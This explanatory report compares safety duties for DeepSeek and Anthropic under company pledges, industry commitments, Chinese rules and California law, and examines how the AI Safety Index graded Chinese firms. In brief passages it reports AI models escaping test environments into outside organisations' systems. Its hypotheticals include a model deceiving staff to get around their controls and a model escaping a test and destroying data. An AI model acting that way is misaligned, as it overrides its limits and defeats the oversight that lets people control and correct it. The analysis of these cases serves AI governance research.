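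Some government actions are not responses to an alleged breach. Hogue-Spears explains that the June 2026 order affecting Fable 5 barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. An analyst should not record the order as a penalty for breaking a safety duty.

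### When a company may have broken its own framework

An incident does not prove that a developer broke its framework. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. To call this a breach of Anthropic's framework, an analyst would need to find the version in force at the time, a promise in it that covered the tests, and evidence that the company broke that promise.

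OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack is a stronger candidate for a breach. NPR reported that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI's framework committed it to that specific monitoring, the admission would be good evidence of a breach. If the framework promised only "appropriate" monitoring, OpenAI could argue that its researchers had wanted more than the framework required. Until someone matches the admission to a clause in the framework, the entry should be "possible departure, not established".

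The weakened pause commitments were revisions, so they do not count as breaches.

In its lawsuit, California argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, some company promises could have legal consequences under general consumer law even where SB 53 does not apply. Analysts might then change the "legal force" entry for such a promise from "voluntary" to "binding through another rule".

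### What a good test result shows

A good test result shows how a model behaved in the test, but not why. If a Chinese chatbot refuses every request for help with a biological weapon, the filing rules may have caused this indirectly, because they include a catch-all for illegal content. Alternatively, the developer may have chosen to train the model to refuse, or copied a safeguard common in the industry.

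A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers because it lacks the ability to give them. In the hypothetical example below, an evaluator asks two models the same 200 dangerous questions.

| Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 190 | 20 |
| Tries to help, but the answer is useless | 6 | 176 |
| Gives useful help | 4 | 4 |

Both models gave useful help on 2% of the questions. Model A's developer has trained it to refuse, while Model B usually answers, but its answers are rarely useful. If the next version of Model B is more capable and refuses no more often, it could be far more dangerous. Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from useless answers and, where they can do so safely, test what the model can do without its safeguards.

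Comparisons across countries and over time can help separate the influence of law from that of company choice. If a developer's Chinese service refuses a request but its overseas service answers, Chinese rules are a plausible reason. If both refuse, the company may have adopted the safeguard everywhere, perhaps because one country required it. A change soon after a new rule takes effect is also useful evidence, provided the developer did not replace the underlying model at the same time.

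Bad test results also need careful interpretation, because they can occur without a violation. The Chinese filing standard lets a provider pass when up to 10% of the sampled answers are unsafe, so one harmful answer does not prove that the provider's assessment was false. A test of an American model can show that its safeguards are weak, but SB 53 requires the developer to follow its own framework, which may not require stronger safeguards.

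## A worked comparison of four duties

Comparing DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework, with Anthropic, which published the first one, is a good test of whether the recording sheet changes an analyst's conclusions. The comparison covers four duties: testing a model before release, labelling AI-generated content, reporting serious incidents, and evaluating catastrophic capabilities with thresholds for action. For each of the two companies, the sheet has one cell per duty at the company, industry and state levels, which makes 24 cells in total.

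The cells for state rules cover China's rules for DeepSeek and U.S. rules for Anthropic. DeepSeek could also have duties in the United States, because SB 53 does not depend on a developer's nationality, but those belong on a separate sheet.

### What the company documents suggest

DeepSeek's account of its training methods lists safety assessments and red-teaming among the company's safety measures, but does not tie them to a release or give capability thresholds. The account is undated, but Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, reported that it came out on a Monday, and Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025) covered it on Monday 1 September.

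DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its terms of use, updated on 27 March, that it has added labels identifying AI-generated content. Users who publish the output must also mark it as AI-generated.

Two other DeepSeek clauses look like incident-reporting duties, but neither commits the company to reporting its own accidents. In its terms of use, DeepSeek says it will report suspected illegal conduct by users to the authorities. Its January 2025 terms for developers require API customers to set up monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures.

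The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and its tests for autonomous research and scheming as solid, but criticises the framework's thresholds for being qualitative.

| Duty | DeepSeek, company level | Anthropic, company level |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Describes testing, but does not tie it to a release (DeepSeek, September 2025) | Framework commits it to testing for dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
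| Labelling AI-generated content | States that it has added labels (DeepSeek, March 2026) | Not yet traced |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not found (DeepSeek, March 2026) | Not yet traced |
| Catastrophic capabilities, with thresholds for action | Not found (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Framework with thresholds; pause pledge weakened (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |

The analyst still has to search Anthropic's usage policy, product terms and compliance documents to fill the two untraced cells. Anthropic's disclosure of incidents in July 2026 was not a promise, so it does not fill the reporting cell.

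From these eight cells, a reader might conclude that Anthropic tests its models for serious dangers and has planned how to respond to them, while DeepSeek mainly labels its output. The reader might also conclude that DeepSeek could release an untested chatbot or conceal a major accident without breaking any rule. Checking these conclusions requires the state rules on labelling and incidents as well as those on testing.

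### Chinese labelling rules

The CAC and MIIT issued the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in March, together with the Ministry of Public Security and the national broadcasting regulator. These labelling measures took effect on 1 September and apply to internet services already covered by the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI.

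The measures distinguish visible labels, which people can see or hear, from embedded labels, which sit in a file's data.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider that generates content | Add visible labels to specified content, including in downloaded files; add embedded labels to file metadata; explain the labels in the user agreement |
| Platform that distributes content | Check for embedded labels and warn viewers |
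| App store | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling documents |
| User who publishes content | Declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function |

A platform's warning depends on the evidence that a file is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata does not, but the user declares the file to be AI-generated, the platform warns that it may be. If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it warns that the file is suspected of being AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform adds its own details to the metadata.

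A provider may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. The exception does not mention embedded labels, so those presumably have to stay. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide either kind of label, or supply tools for doing so.

The technical details are in GB 45438-2025, which Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) identifies as a mandatory standard. It took effect on the same day as the measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets these requirements for visible labels:

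| Content | Form of the label | Position and minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle; legible |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner; characters at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Audio | Spoken words at normal speed, or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; at least 5% of the shortest side and two seconds long |
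| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening scene; at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat or other interactive screen | Words that stay on display | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen such as the top or bottom |

A label in words must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with "generated" or "synthesised". The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". On an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high.

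The embedded label is a metadata field whose name contains "AIGC". It records whether the content is, may be or is suspected of being AI-generated. It also records the names or codes of the provider and the distributor, and the number each has given the content. The provider can add a digital signature to protect the label from tampering. The measures encourage watermarks hidden in the content itself, and the standard allows them but does not require them.

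Providers must submit their labelling documents during algorithm filing and the security assessment, so the CAC can check labels before and after a launch. The measures set no penalties of their own and refer officials to other laws and rules.

DeepSeek's labels fit these rules closely. They appear on its welcome page, at the end of generated text and at the bottom of the chat screen. Gizmochina reported that DeepSeek also embeds the content type, company name and an identification number. The company announced the labels on the day the measures took effect, and its terms of use repeat much of the ban on altering or hiding them. The company-level cell therefore very likely exists because of the state rule, which requires providers to explain their labels in their user agreements.

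### The closest American labelling rules

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is the closest American counterpart. The state enacted it in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026, so an analyst should check for further amendments. The act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users to embed details such as the provider's name, the system version and the creation time in images, video and audio. Providers must also offer users a visible label and a free tool for detecting the provider's own content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately.

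California's act does not require labels on text, which is most of what Anthropic's Claude models produce. It leaves it to users to add a visible label, whereas the Chinese measures require providers to add one unless the user asks for a version without it.

An older California law, SB 1001, does apply to text. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company could comply without labelling every answer, because the law targets deception. No federal statute imposes a general labelling duty.

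In July 2023, Anthropic and six other American companies promised the White House that they would develop ways for users to identify AI-generated audio and visual content. That promise does not cover text either.

### Chinese incident-reporting rules

In September 2025, the CAC published its measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties to report come from the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. In answers published by Huanqiu, a CAC official said the measures detail the duty in what was then Article 25 of the Cybersecurity Law. The analyst should record one duty, with the statutes as its legal basis and the measures as the source of the procedure and deadlines.

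The duty applies to network operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the measures, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. Causes can include attacks, human actions, technical vulnerabilities and natural disasters.

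An annex sorts incidents into four levels, and meeting any one criterion can be enough to place an incident at a level. Operators must report the top three levels. Translators name the levels differently. The table uses the names and figures in AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025).

| Level | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss | Failure of critical infrastructure |
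|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan | More than 10 minutes |
| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan | More than 1 hour |
| Particularly major | 100 million or more | More than 100 million yuan | More than 6 hours |

The annex also covers long outages of government websites, disruption to transport and utilities, and the spread of harmful information through official or major news sites. Each level has a general category for other threats of similar severity.

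The deadline for the first report depends on the operator.

| Operator or system | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The responsible regulator and the police |
| Central government bodies and their direct affiliates | 2 hours | Their own cyberspace affairs office |
| Other network operators | 4 hours | The provincial CAC office |

DeepSeek would normally have four hours to report the incident, unless it affected systems that count as critical infrastructure. Operators must also report suspected crimes to the police and follow any additional rules for their industry.

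The first report describes the affected systems, the incident, its effects and the response. It also covers the likely cause, possible further harm and leads for investigators. An operator that cannot yet explain the cause or the likely course of events can report the basic facts first and the rest later, but the sources disagree on the deadline for the rest. China Law Library translates the limit as 24 hours, while AnJie Broad translates the same provision as "in a timely manner" and reproduces an official form that allows 72 hours after the first report. The form is good evidence of what officials accept, but an analyst should check the Chinese text before recording a deadline. A full analysis is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution.

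An operator that fails to report faces penalties under existing laws, with heavier penalties if a late, false or incomplete report leads to serious harm. The maximum fine that AnJie Broad warns of, 5% of annual turnover, applies only under the Personal Information Protection Law. Officials can reduce or waive a penalty if the operator took reasonable precautions, reported the incident properly and limited the damage.

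### The full comparison

The analyst can use these rules to complete the other 16 cells. The tables below give the date of each company document or pledge and the date each state rule took effect.

**DeepSeek**

| Duty | Company | Industry | State (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Describes testing, but does not tie it to a release (DeepSeek, September 2025) | Promises assessments before models and services become public (AIIA commitments, December 2024) | Security assessment for public services, mainly about content (Interim Measures, August 2023) |
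| Labelling | States that it has added labels (DeepSeek, March 2026) | Not found (AIIA commitments, December 2024) | Visible and embedded labels (labelling measures and GB 45438-2025, September 2025) |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not found (DeepSeek, March 2026) | Promises to manage and fix risks, but not to report incidents (AIIA commitments, December 2024) | Report serious network incidents, normally within four hours (China Law Library, November 2025) |
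| Catastrophic capabilities, with thresholds for action | Not found (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | "Risk baselines" with no planned response (AIIA commitments, December 2024) | Voluntary tests for loss of control, with no thresholds (AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025) |

**Anthropic**

| Duty | Company | Industry | State (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Framework commits it to testing for dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Promises a framework explaining how it assesses risks (Seoul commitments, May 2024) | Follow its published framework and summarise risk assessments at release (SB 53, January 2026) |
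| Labelling | Not yet traced | Promises ways to identify AI-generated audio and visual content (White House commitments, July 2023) | Embedded labels and optional visible labels, but not for text (SB 942, August 2026) |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not yet traced | Shares information with other developers; terms unpublished (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) | Report critical safety incidents to California (SB 53, January 2026) |
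| Catastrophic capabilities, with thresholds for action | Framework with thresholds; pause pledge weakened (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) | Promises to explain when it might not deploy a model (Seoul commitments, May 2024) | Publish and follow a framework that addresses thresholds (SB 53, January 2026) |

As the added cells show, DeepSeek could not lawfully launch an untested chatbot in China, because its public service needs a security assessment. It has also promised through the AIIA to assess its models. According to Zhang and colleagues, that pledge includes continuous testing throughout a model's life, with red-teaming and alignment checks.

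The conclusion about incidents changes for both companies. Neither company-level cell contains a promise to report incidents, but the law requires both companies to report some. DeepSeek still has the more extensive labelling duty, though the state cell shows that this is mainly because of the law.

The conclusion about catastrophic capabilities still holds. DeepSeek has no duty at any level to act when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and its reported but unpublished tests do not change that. Anthropic's position looks stronger than it did at company level, because the company is almost certainly large enough for SB 53 to make its published framework binding. The analyst has to check which document Anthropic publishes to comply with the act, because a promise that appears only in another company policy may still be voluntary.

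### Where similar duties do not match

Both companies have duties to test before release, but DeepSeek's mainly concerns content and Anthropic's concerns catastrophic risk, so neither can replace the other. The American side also has gaps when compared against the Chinese list. For example, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to test for discrimination.

"Release" also means different things for the two companies. DeepSeek publishes its model weights under a licence that lets anyone download and run them, while Anthropic provides Claude as a service. DeepSeek's voluntary AIIA pledge may therefore cover more of its releases than its binding duty.

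Most of the numerical limits in GB/T 45654-2025 are pass rates for data or answers. They show that regulators are willing to set numbers. Zhang and colleagues argue that they also show a willingness to impose safety standards based on capabilities, but a capability threshold would apply even if the model usually refused to help.

The two incident-reporting duties are the easiest to confuse because both require reports to authorities on short deadlines. The hypothetical cases below show what each duty would cover, assuming the Chinese operator does not run critical infrastructure.

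| Event | Chinese network-incident rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker steals the personal information of two million chatbot users | Report within four hours | No report unless the event also meets the act's definition of a critical safety incident |
| A thief copies unreleased model weights, causing a direct loss of 50 million yuan but no injuries | Probably report within four hours | No report on these facts |
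| During ordinary use inside the company, a model deceives staff to get around their controls, materially increasing catastrophic risk but causing no damage | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
| A laboratory test shows that a model can give expert help with a dangerous virus | No report on these facts | No incident report, though the developer may have to summarise the result at release |

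The Chinese rules depend on harm to networks, systems or data, so discovering a dangerous capability in a laboratory would not normally trigger them. They could still apply to an AI accident. For example, if a model escaped from a test environment and destroyed a customer's data, the operator might have to report the damage, whatever the model's role in it. The general category for other serious threats also gives officials some discretion.

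An analyst should therefore enter "present but about a different risk" for DeepSeek's incident duty. SB 53 comes closer to the laboratory case because it includes a trigger for deception, but it does not create a general duty to report dangerous test results.

TC260's emergency response guide specifically addresses generative AI services, which seems to bring the Chinese rules closer to AI accidents. But according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide ranks severity by factors such as business losses and the importance of the affected service and data. A capability that has not yet caused a loss would fit these criteria poorly.

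### How the counting rule changes the result

Before comparing the two companies, an analyst has to decide which documents count. The table shows the effect of counting only binding duties, then adding recommended standards, and finally drafts.

| Documents counted | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties only | Content-focused assessment, labels and network-incident reports; no catastrophic threshold | Duties to follow its framework, report critical incidents and label some media |
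| Recommended standards added | Detailed test criteria from GB/T 45654-2025; still no catastrophic threshold | Voluntary technical standards; no new duty to act at a threshold |
| Drafts added | Possible tests for help with cyberattacks; still no clear threshold for action | Possible federal duties, which might replace some state duties |

Counting only binding duties excludes DeepSeek's AIIA pledge, which contains the clearest promise to test its downloadable models. It also excludes Anthropic's Seoul pledge, but this matters less because SB 53 separately requires a framework.

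The comparison should count a binding document only where it imposes a binding duty. Listing the amended Cybersecurity Law under the duty to assess catastrophic risk would wrongly fill an empty cell because, as JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, also notes, the law's AI provision is only a statement of principle.

Adding recommended standards makes DeepSeek's testing duty much more detailed. Parts of GB/T 45654-2025 may already belong in the first row as "binding through another rule". If so, the analyst should not count the same test again as a voluntary duty. The mandatory labelling standard belongs in the first row regardless.

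The fourth duty does not change at this stage. Counting guidance as well would add the Governance Framework's advice to test for loss of control, but no threshold. Anyone who counts voluntary Chinese standards should also count voluntary American ones, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Drafts affect the fourth duty most, but they are the least reliable evidence. The Shanghai draft would add tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, though DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and might never fall within its scope. The draft also does not require a developer to withhold a model that the tests show has dangerous capabilities. In early 2024, a draft standard included a duty on long-term risks that the final version left out, so an analyst who counted drafts then would have credited China with that duty.

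Drafts could also remove existing duties if adopted. The FRONTIER Act could displace state rules, so an analyst who counts its duties alongside those in SB 53 could attribute to Anthropic two sets of duties that may never apply together. The analyst should list drafts in a separate column and note which existing duties each would replace.

Under all three rules, DeepSeek has no duty to act when a model crosses a catastrophic capability threshold. This is the most reliable difference in the comparison because it does not depend on how generously the analyst treats voluntary or unfinished documents.

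### Why there is no total score

The filled cells are not independent, so giving each one a point and comparing the totals would count some practices more than once. DeepSeek's terms of use and the labelling measures describe largely the same labels. Anthropic's framework fills two company-level cells, and SB 53 turns the same framework into a state duty.

The total would also depend on how the analyst divided the duties. Treating visible and embedded labels as two duties would add a point for DeepSeek without changing what it has to do. Adding a row for training-data checks would probably favour DeepSeek, and one for whistleblower protection would probably favour Anthropic.

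Simple scoring works better for narrower questions. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek one point on disclosing how it processes training data and zero on disclosing the name of its web crawler. Each point records whether a particular piece of information is public. In the 24 cells, by contrast, one point could stand for either a two-second label on a video or a promise to withhold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

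Weights would make those value judgements explicit, but they would not settle how to score the empty cells. If "not found" and "not yet traced" both scored zero, Anthropic would lose points for documents the analyst had not checked.

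## What changed when the AI Safety Index took Chinese regulation into account

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives each developer the kind of total score that the 24 cells cannot support. It is still worth studying because its last three editions tried different ways of grading Chinese and American companies fairly.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to both Chinese companies in its sample, Z.ai and DeepSeek. It did not adjust the grades, but cautioned beside them that the index measured self-governance and information sharing, which were less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relied less on self-governance because it already regulated advanced AI. For the Winter 2025 edition, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each subject they graded. The Summer 2026 edition kept these summaries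 and added the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### How the index produces a grade

The institute's staff collect evidence on each company for a list of indicators, such as whether it pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

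Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The index sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a current-harms grade mainly on benchmarks and another on watermarking. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. In Winter 2025, for example, Z.ai's domain scores ranged from 0.33 for existential safety to 1.92 for information sharing and averaged 1.12.

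This method limits how much any one law can affect the overall score. If every reviewer raised a company's current-harms grade from D to C because of a labelling rule, the company's overall score would rise by only 0.17.

The institute let reviewers draw their own conclusions from the Chinese summaries. It did not tell them, for example, to give at least a D to any company whose government requires testing. It also said that the European and American rules it summarised did not set grading thresholds. Discretion is reasonable, since there is no obvious formula for how much a filing duty should count compared with a published safety framework. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight each reviewer gave to the law.

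### Scores in the three editions

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

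From Summer to Winter 2025, when the institute added summaries of Chinese regulation for reviewers, Z.ai gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek gained 0.65. The other five companies in both editions gained an average of 0.11. All three Chinese companies scored lower in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2025, but reviewers had the summaries in both of those editions, so the decline does not show what changed when the institute added them.

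The safety-framework grades moved much less.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | F | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F (0.55) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F (0.55) | F |

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute attributed the small increases for Z.ai and Alibaba to their dedicated safety teams. Companies without a framework also got some credit for signing joint pledges, though one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic".

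In Winter 2025, reviewers had also noted Z.ai's commitment to disclose system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to regulators if testing put a model above the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. This commitment should have its own row on the recording sheet, as a duty to disclose rather than a duty to withhold the model.

### Where reviewers credited Chinese law

Winter 2025 reviewers credited two binding Chinese requirements in particular. In the current-harms domain, they commended the rules on visible and embedded labels. In information sharing, they acknowledged that mandatory incident reporting strengthened "baseline transparency". The Future of Life Institute concluded that domestic regulation made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

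The credit for labelling is easier to justify, because the law requires what the indicator measures. But the indicator is supposed to cover real-world implementation, and the 2026 evidence sheet doesn't show this for the three Chinese companies. It gives them one shared "yes", supported by a description of the national standard and a remark that the government enforces it. For Google, it describes an actual watermarking system, SynthID. The evidence for the Chinese companies establishes that they have a duty to label, but an analyst would also want to see labels in each company's products, as DeepSeek's users can.

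The incident-reporting credit is more generous. The index assesses reporting of serious AI-related incidents, but the Chinese duty mainly concerns networks and data, and DeepSeek could comply fully without the public learning about any incident.

Reviewers gave no similar credit for existential safety, where all three Chinese companies failed in both editions. For risk assessment, the 2026 summary listed no binding national rules that applied, so the security assessment, which focuses on content, did not count as a substitute for testing for dangerous capabilities.

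The Future of Life Institute also wrote in 2026 that each Chinese company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". This could mean that regulation raised the ratings, which would suggest that the added context helped Chinese companies, or that regulation explained why the companies had published so little, which would suggest that the context did not help them.

### A contradiction in the summaries

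The 2026 summaries differ somewhat on what Chinese standards cover. The risk assessment summary states that no national standard, even a recommended one, explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. But according to the safety frameworks summary, an appendix to a recommended standard on AI risk management lists loss of control and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction among the sources of risk. The Future of Life Institute identifies this standard as GB/T 46347-2025.

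The two statements are compatible only if "addresses" means explaining how to assess these risks, not just naming them. The standard covers an organisation's ability to identify risks, and the summary mentions no capability threshold or duty to withhold a model. An analyst should therefore add GB/T 46347-2025 to the list of Chinese documents that name catastrophic risks, and check the full text before repeating that no national standard addresses them.

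### Why the scores cannot isolate the effect of the context

In Winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained on average about 0.47 points more than the other companies, which suggests that the Chinese summaries added about that much. This estimate is reliable only if nothing else affected the Chinese companies differently, but several other things also changed.

- **Indicators.** The number rose from 33 to 35 and then to 37. The Winter 2025 additions included signing the Seoul commitments, which Z.ai had done, and endorsing a statement against building superintelligence before it is safe, which Z.ai's leadership had done.
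- **Reviewers.** The panel went from six members to eight and then seven. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined in Winter 2025 and may have known the Chinese rules without reading a summary.
- **Evidence.** The companies released new models. Between the last two editions, the institute moved from Z.ai's GLM-4.6 to GLM-5 and from DeepSeek's R1 to V4.
- **Companies.** Alibaba joined the index in Winter 2025 and Mistral in Summer 2026. The grading scales are absolute, but a reviewer might still judge DeepSeek differently with Mistral alongside it.
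- **The summaries themselves.** The Winter 2025 version said that most Chinese drafts were likely to become law with few changes, while the 2026 version stressed that drafts create no enforceable obligations.

The domain grades also cast doubt on the estimate. In risk assessment, Z.ai rose from F to D+ and DeepSeek from F to D, although the summary for that domain reported no binding national rules on frontier risks. A more obvious explanation for Z.ai's improvement is that reviewers praised it as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. DeepSeek's rise from F to C- in information sharing fits the legal explanation better, since reviewers mentioned the incident-reporting law and the company's contributions to national standards.

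The 2026 decline is just as hard to interpret. Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from D to F in governance. According to the Future of Life Institute, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at these companies, while others noted that nobody had reported whistleblower retaliation there. Both grades could have fallen because the panel became less forgiving of missing evidence, even if neither company had changed.

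Letter grades can exaggerate small movements too. In the results tables, OpenAI fell from C+ to C on a change of 0.03 points.

### The "complete passivity" objection

The 2026 AI Safety Index criticizes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" and advises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to do their own safety research.

The published comment is brief, but a good argument supports it. A developer sees its model's abilities before any regulator does, and rules take time to write. If the developer waits for an instruction that the regulator does not yet know is needed, nobody deals with the danger.

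In Winter 2025, reviewers had praised Z.ai for being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. The two judgements are compatible because a company can let officials take charge of a crisis without waiting for them to decide which dangers to look for.

Compliance may be the form of commitment that China expects of companies. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the scarcity of voluntary commitments may partly reflect different regulatory expectations and different channels for influencing policy. A provider that fails a Chinese assessment can lose access to the market, a stronger incentive than many company promises create. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also taken an active role in regulation by helping to write national standards.

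How well each argument works depends on whether there is a rule to comply with.

| Subject | Chinese state rule | Which argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | Binding | The reply: the rule requires labels even on text, for which the index found none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI |
| Personal data | Binding | The reply, with a caveat: a Chinese government centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more data than users had authorised |
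| Incident reporting | Binding, mainly for networks and data | The reply for data breaches, the objection for dangerous capabilities |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary guidance | The objection |
| Withholding a model above a threshold | None found | The objection |

The reply works for ordinary harms but not for catastrophic ones, because complying with the law cannot show that a company is committed to a duty the state has not imposed.

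Even just following government guidance would probably require more than these companies have shown. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends regular testing, but the index found no published biological, chemical or cyber risk evaluations for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai published GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the index did not count it as risk assessment, although Anthropic used the same test to assess cyber risk. The Chinese companies may have run other tests privately, but the public record does not clearly show that they followed the guidance, let alone went beyond it.

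### What the benchmarks add

Some benchmark results in the 2026 index allow a rough check on whether models behave better in areas that Chinese rules cover. Stanford University's HELM Safety covers harms such as violence, discrimination and sexual content, which overlap with the Chinese assessment standard. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests across 314 risk categories, including cybersecurity. The virology test consists of hazardous expert-level questions that a model should refuse. The index labels this column "refusal", but lower scores are better, so the figures appear to show how often a model failed to refuse.

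| Company | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Virology test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 98.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100.0 |

Alibaba's results are consistent with regulation having shaped its safeguards. Its model had the best HELM Safety score in the index but apparently refused almost none of the virology questions. Google DeepMind's and Z.ai's results fit this explanation less well. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers biological weapons, but its model did no better than Alibaba's on virology. Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score, including in the group of risks that covers cybersecurity, although the Chinese assessment standard does not list help with cyberattacks. A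 company can evidently build safeguards that no regulator requires, or promise to manage biological risks and still have a model that answers the virology questions.

These scores are another possible explanation for the current-harms grades. In 2026, Z.ai rose from D to C- in that domain, and Alibaba from D+ to C-. Reviewers said Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than expected, but the published comments on the domain do not mention Chinese labelling law.

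### How to test the effect of regulatory context

To isolate the effect of the regulatory context, the institute would have to have reviewers grade the same evidence with and without it. It could remove all the legal summaries from the 2026 evidence and randomly assign reviewers to four groups.

| Group | Chinese summaries | American state-law summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
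| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

Every group would grade the same companies on the same indicators. Comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 would show the average effect of the Chinese summaries, separate from the effect of the American laws. The evidence sheets would need careful editing, because the shared "yes" for Chinese watermarking already contains legal information.

The study should collect a grade for each indicator as well as each domain. Otherwise, credit for labelling could be lost in a current-harms grade that mostly reflects benchmarks. Organisers should also ask reviewers beforehand what they know about Chinese law and spread the experts evenly across the groups, because reviewers who know the rules cannot grade as if those rules did not exist.

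The current panel is too small to compare reviewers who receive the Chinese summaries with reviewers who don't. If reviewers' grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the organisers would need about 31 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. That effect is about the size of Z.ai's rise in Winter 2025. The institute could replace the assumed 0.7 with the actual figure from its confidential grades.

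A smaller study could ask each reviewer to grade twice. Before the second round, half would receive the Chinese summaries and the other half an equally long, irrelevant text, since people may change their grades simply because they look again. If the changes between rounds had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, 11 reviewers in each half would be enough. However, reviewers might guess the study's purpose and adjust their grades to suit it.

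The pattern across domains would be more informative than the change in the total.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Chinese grades rise only on indicators with a matching rule | Reviewers used the summaries as intended |
| Chinese grades rise in existential safety as well | Reviewers gave credit for regulation in general, including for risks it does not cover |
| American grades also change when reviewers see the Chinese rules | The summaries changed the standard that reviewers applied to everyone |
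| No grades change | Reviewers already knew the rules or gave them no weight |
| Chinese grades fall | Reviewers concluded that the companies had done only what the law required |

The last result is plausible, given the passivity objection. A reviewer who learns that the law requires a label might give the company less credit for adding it.

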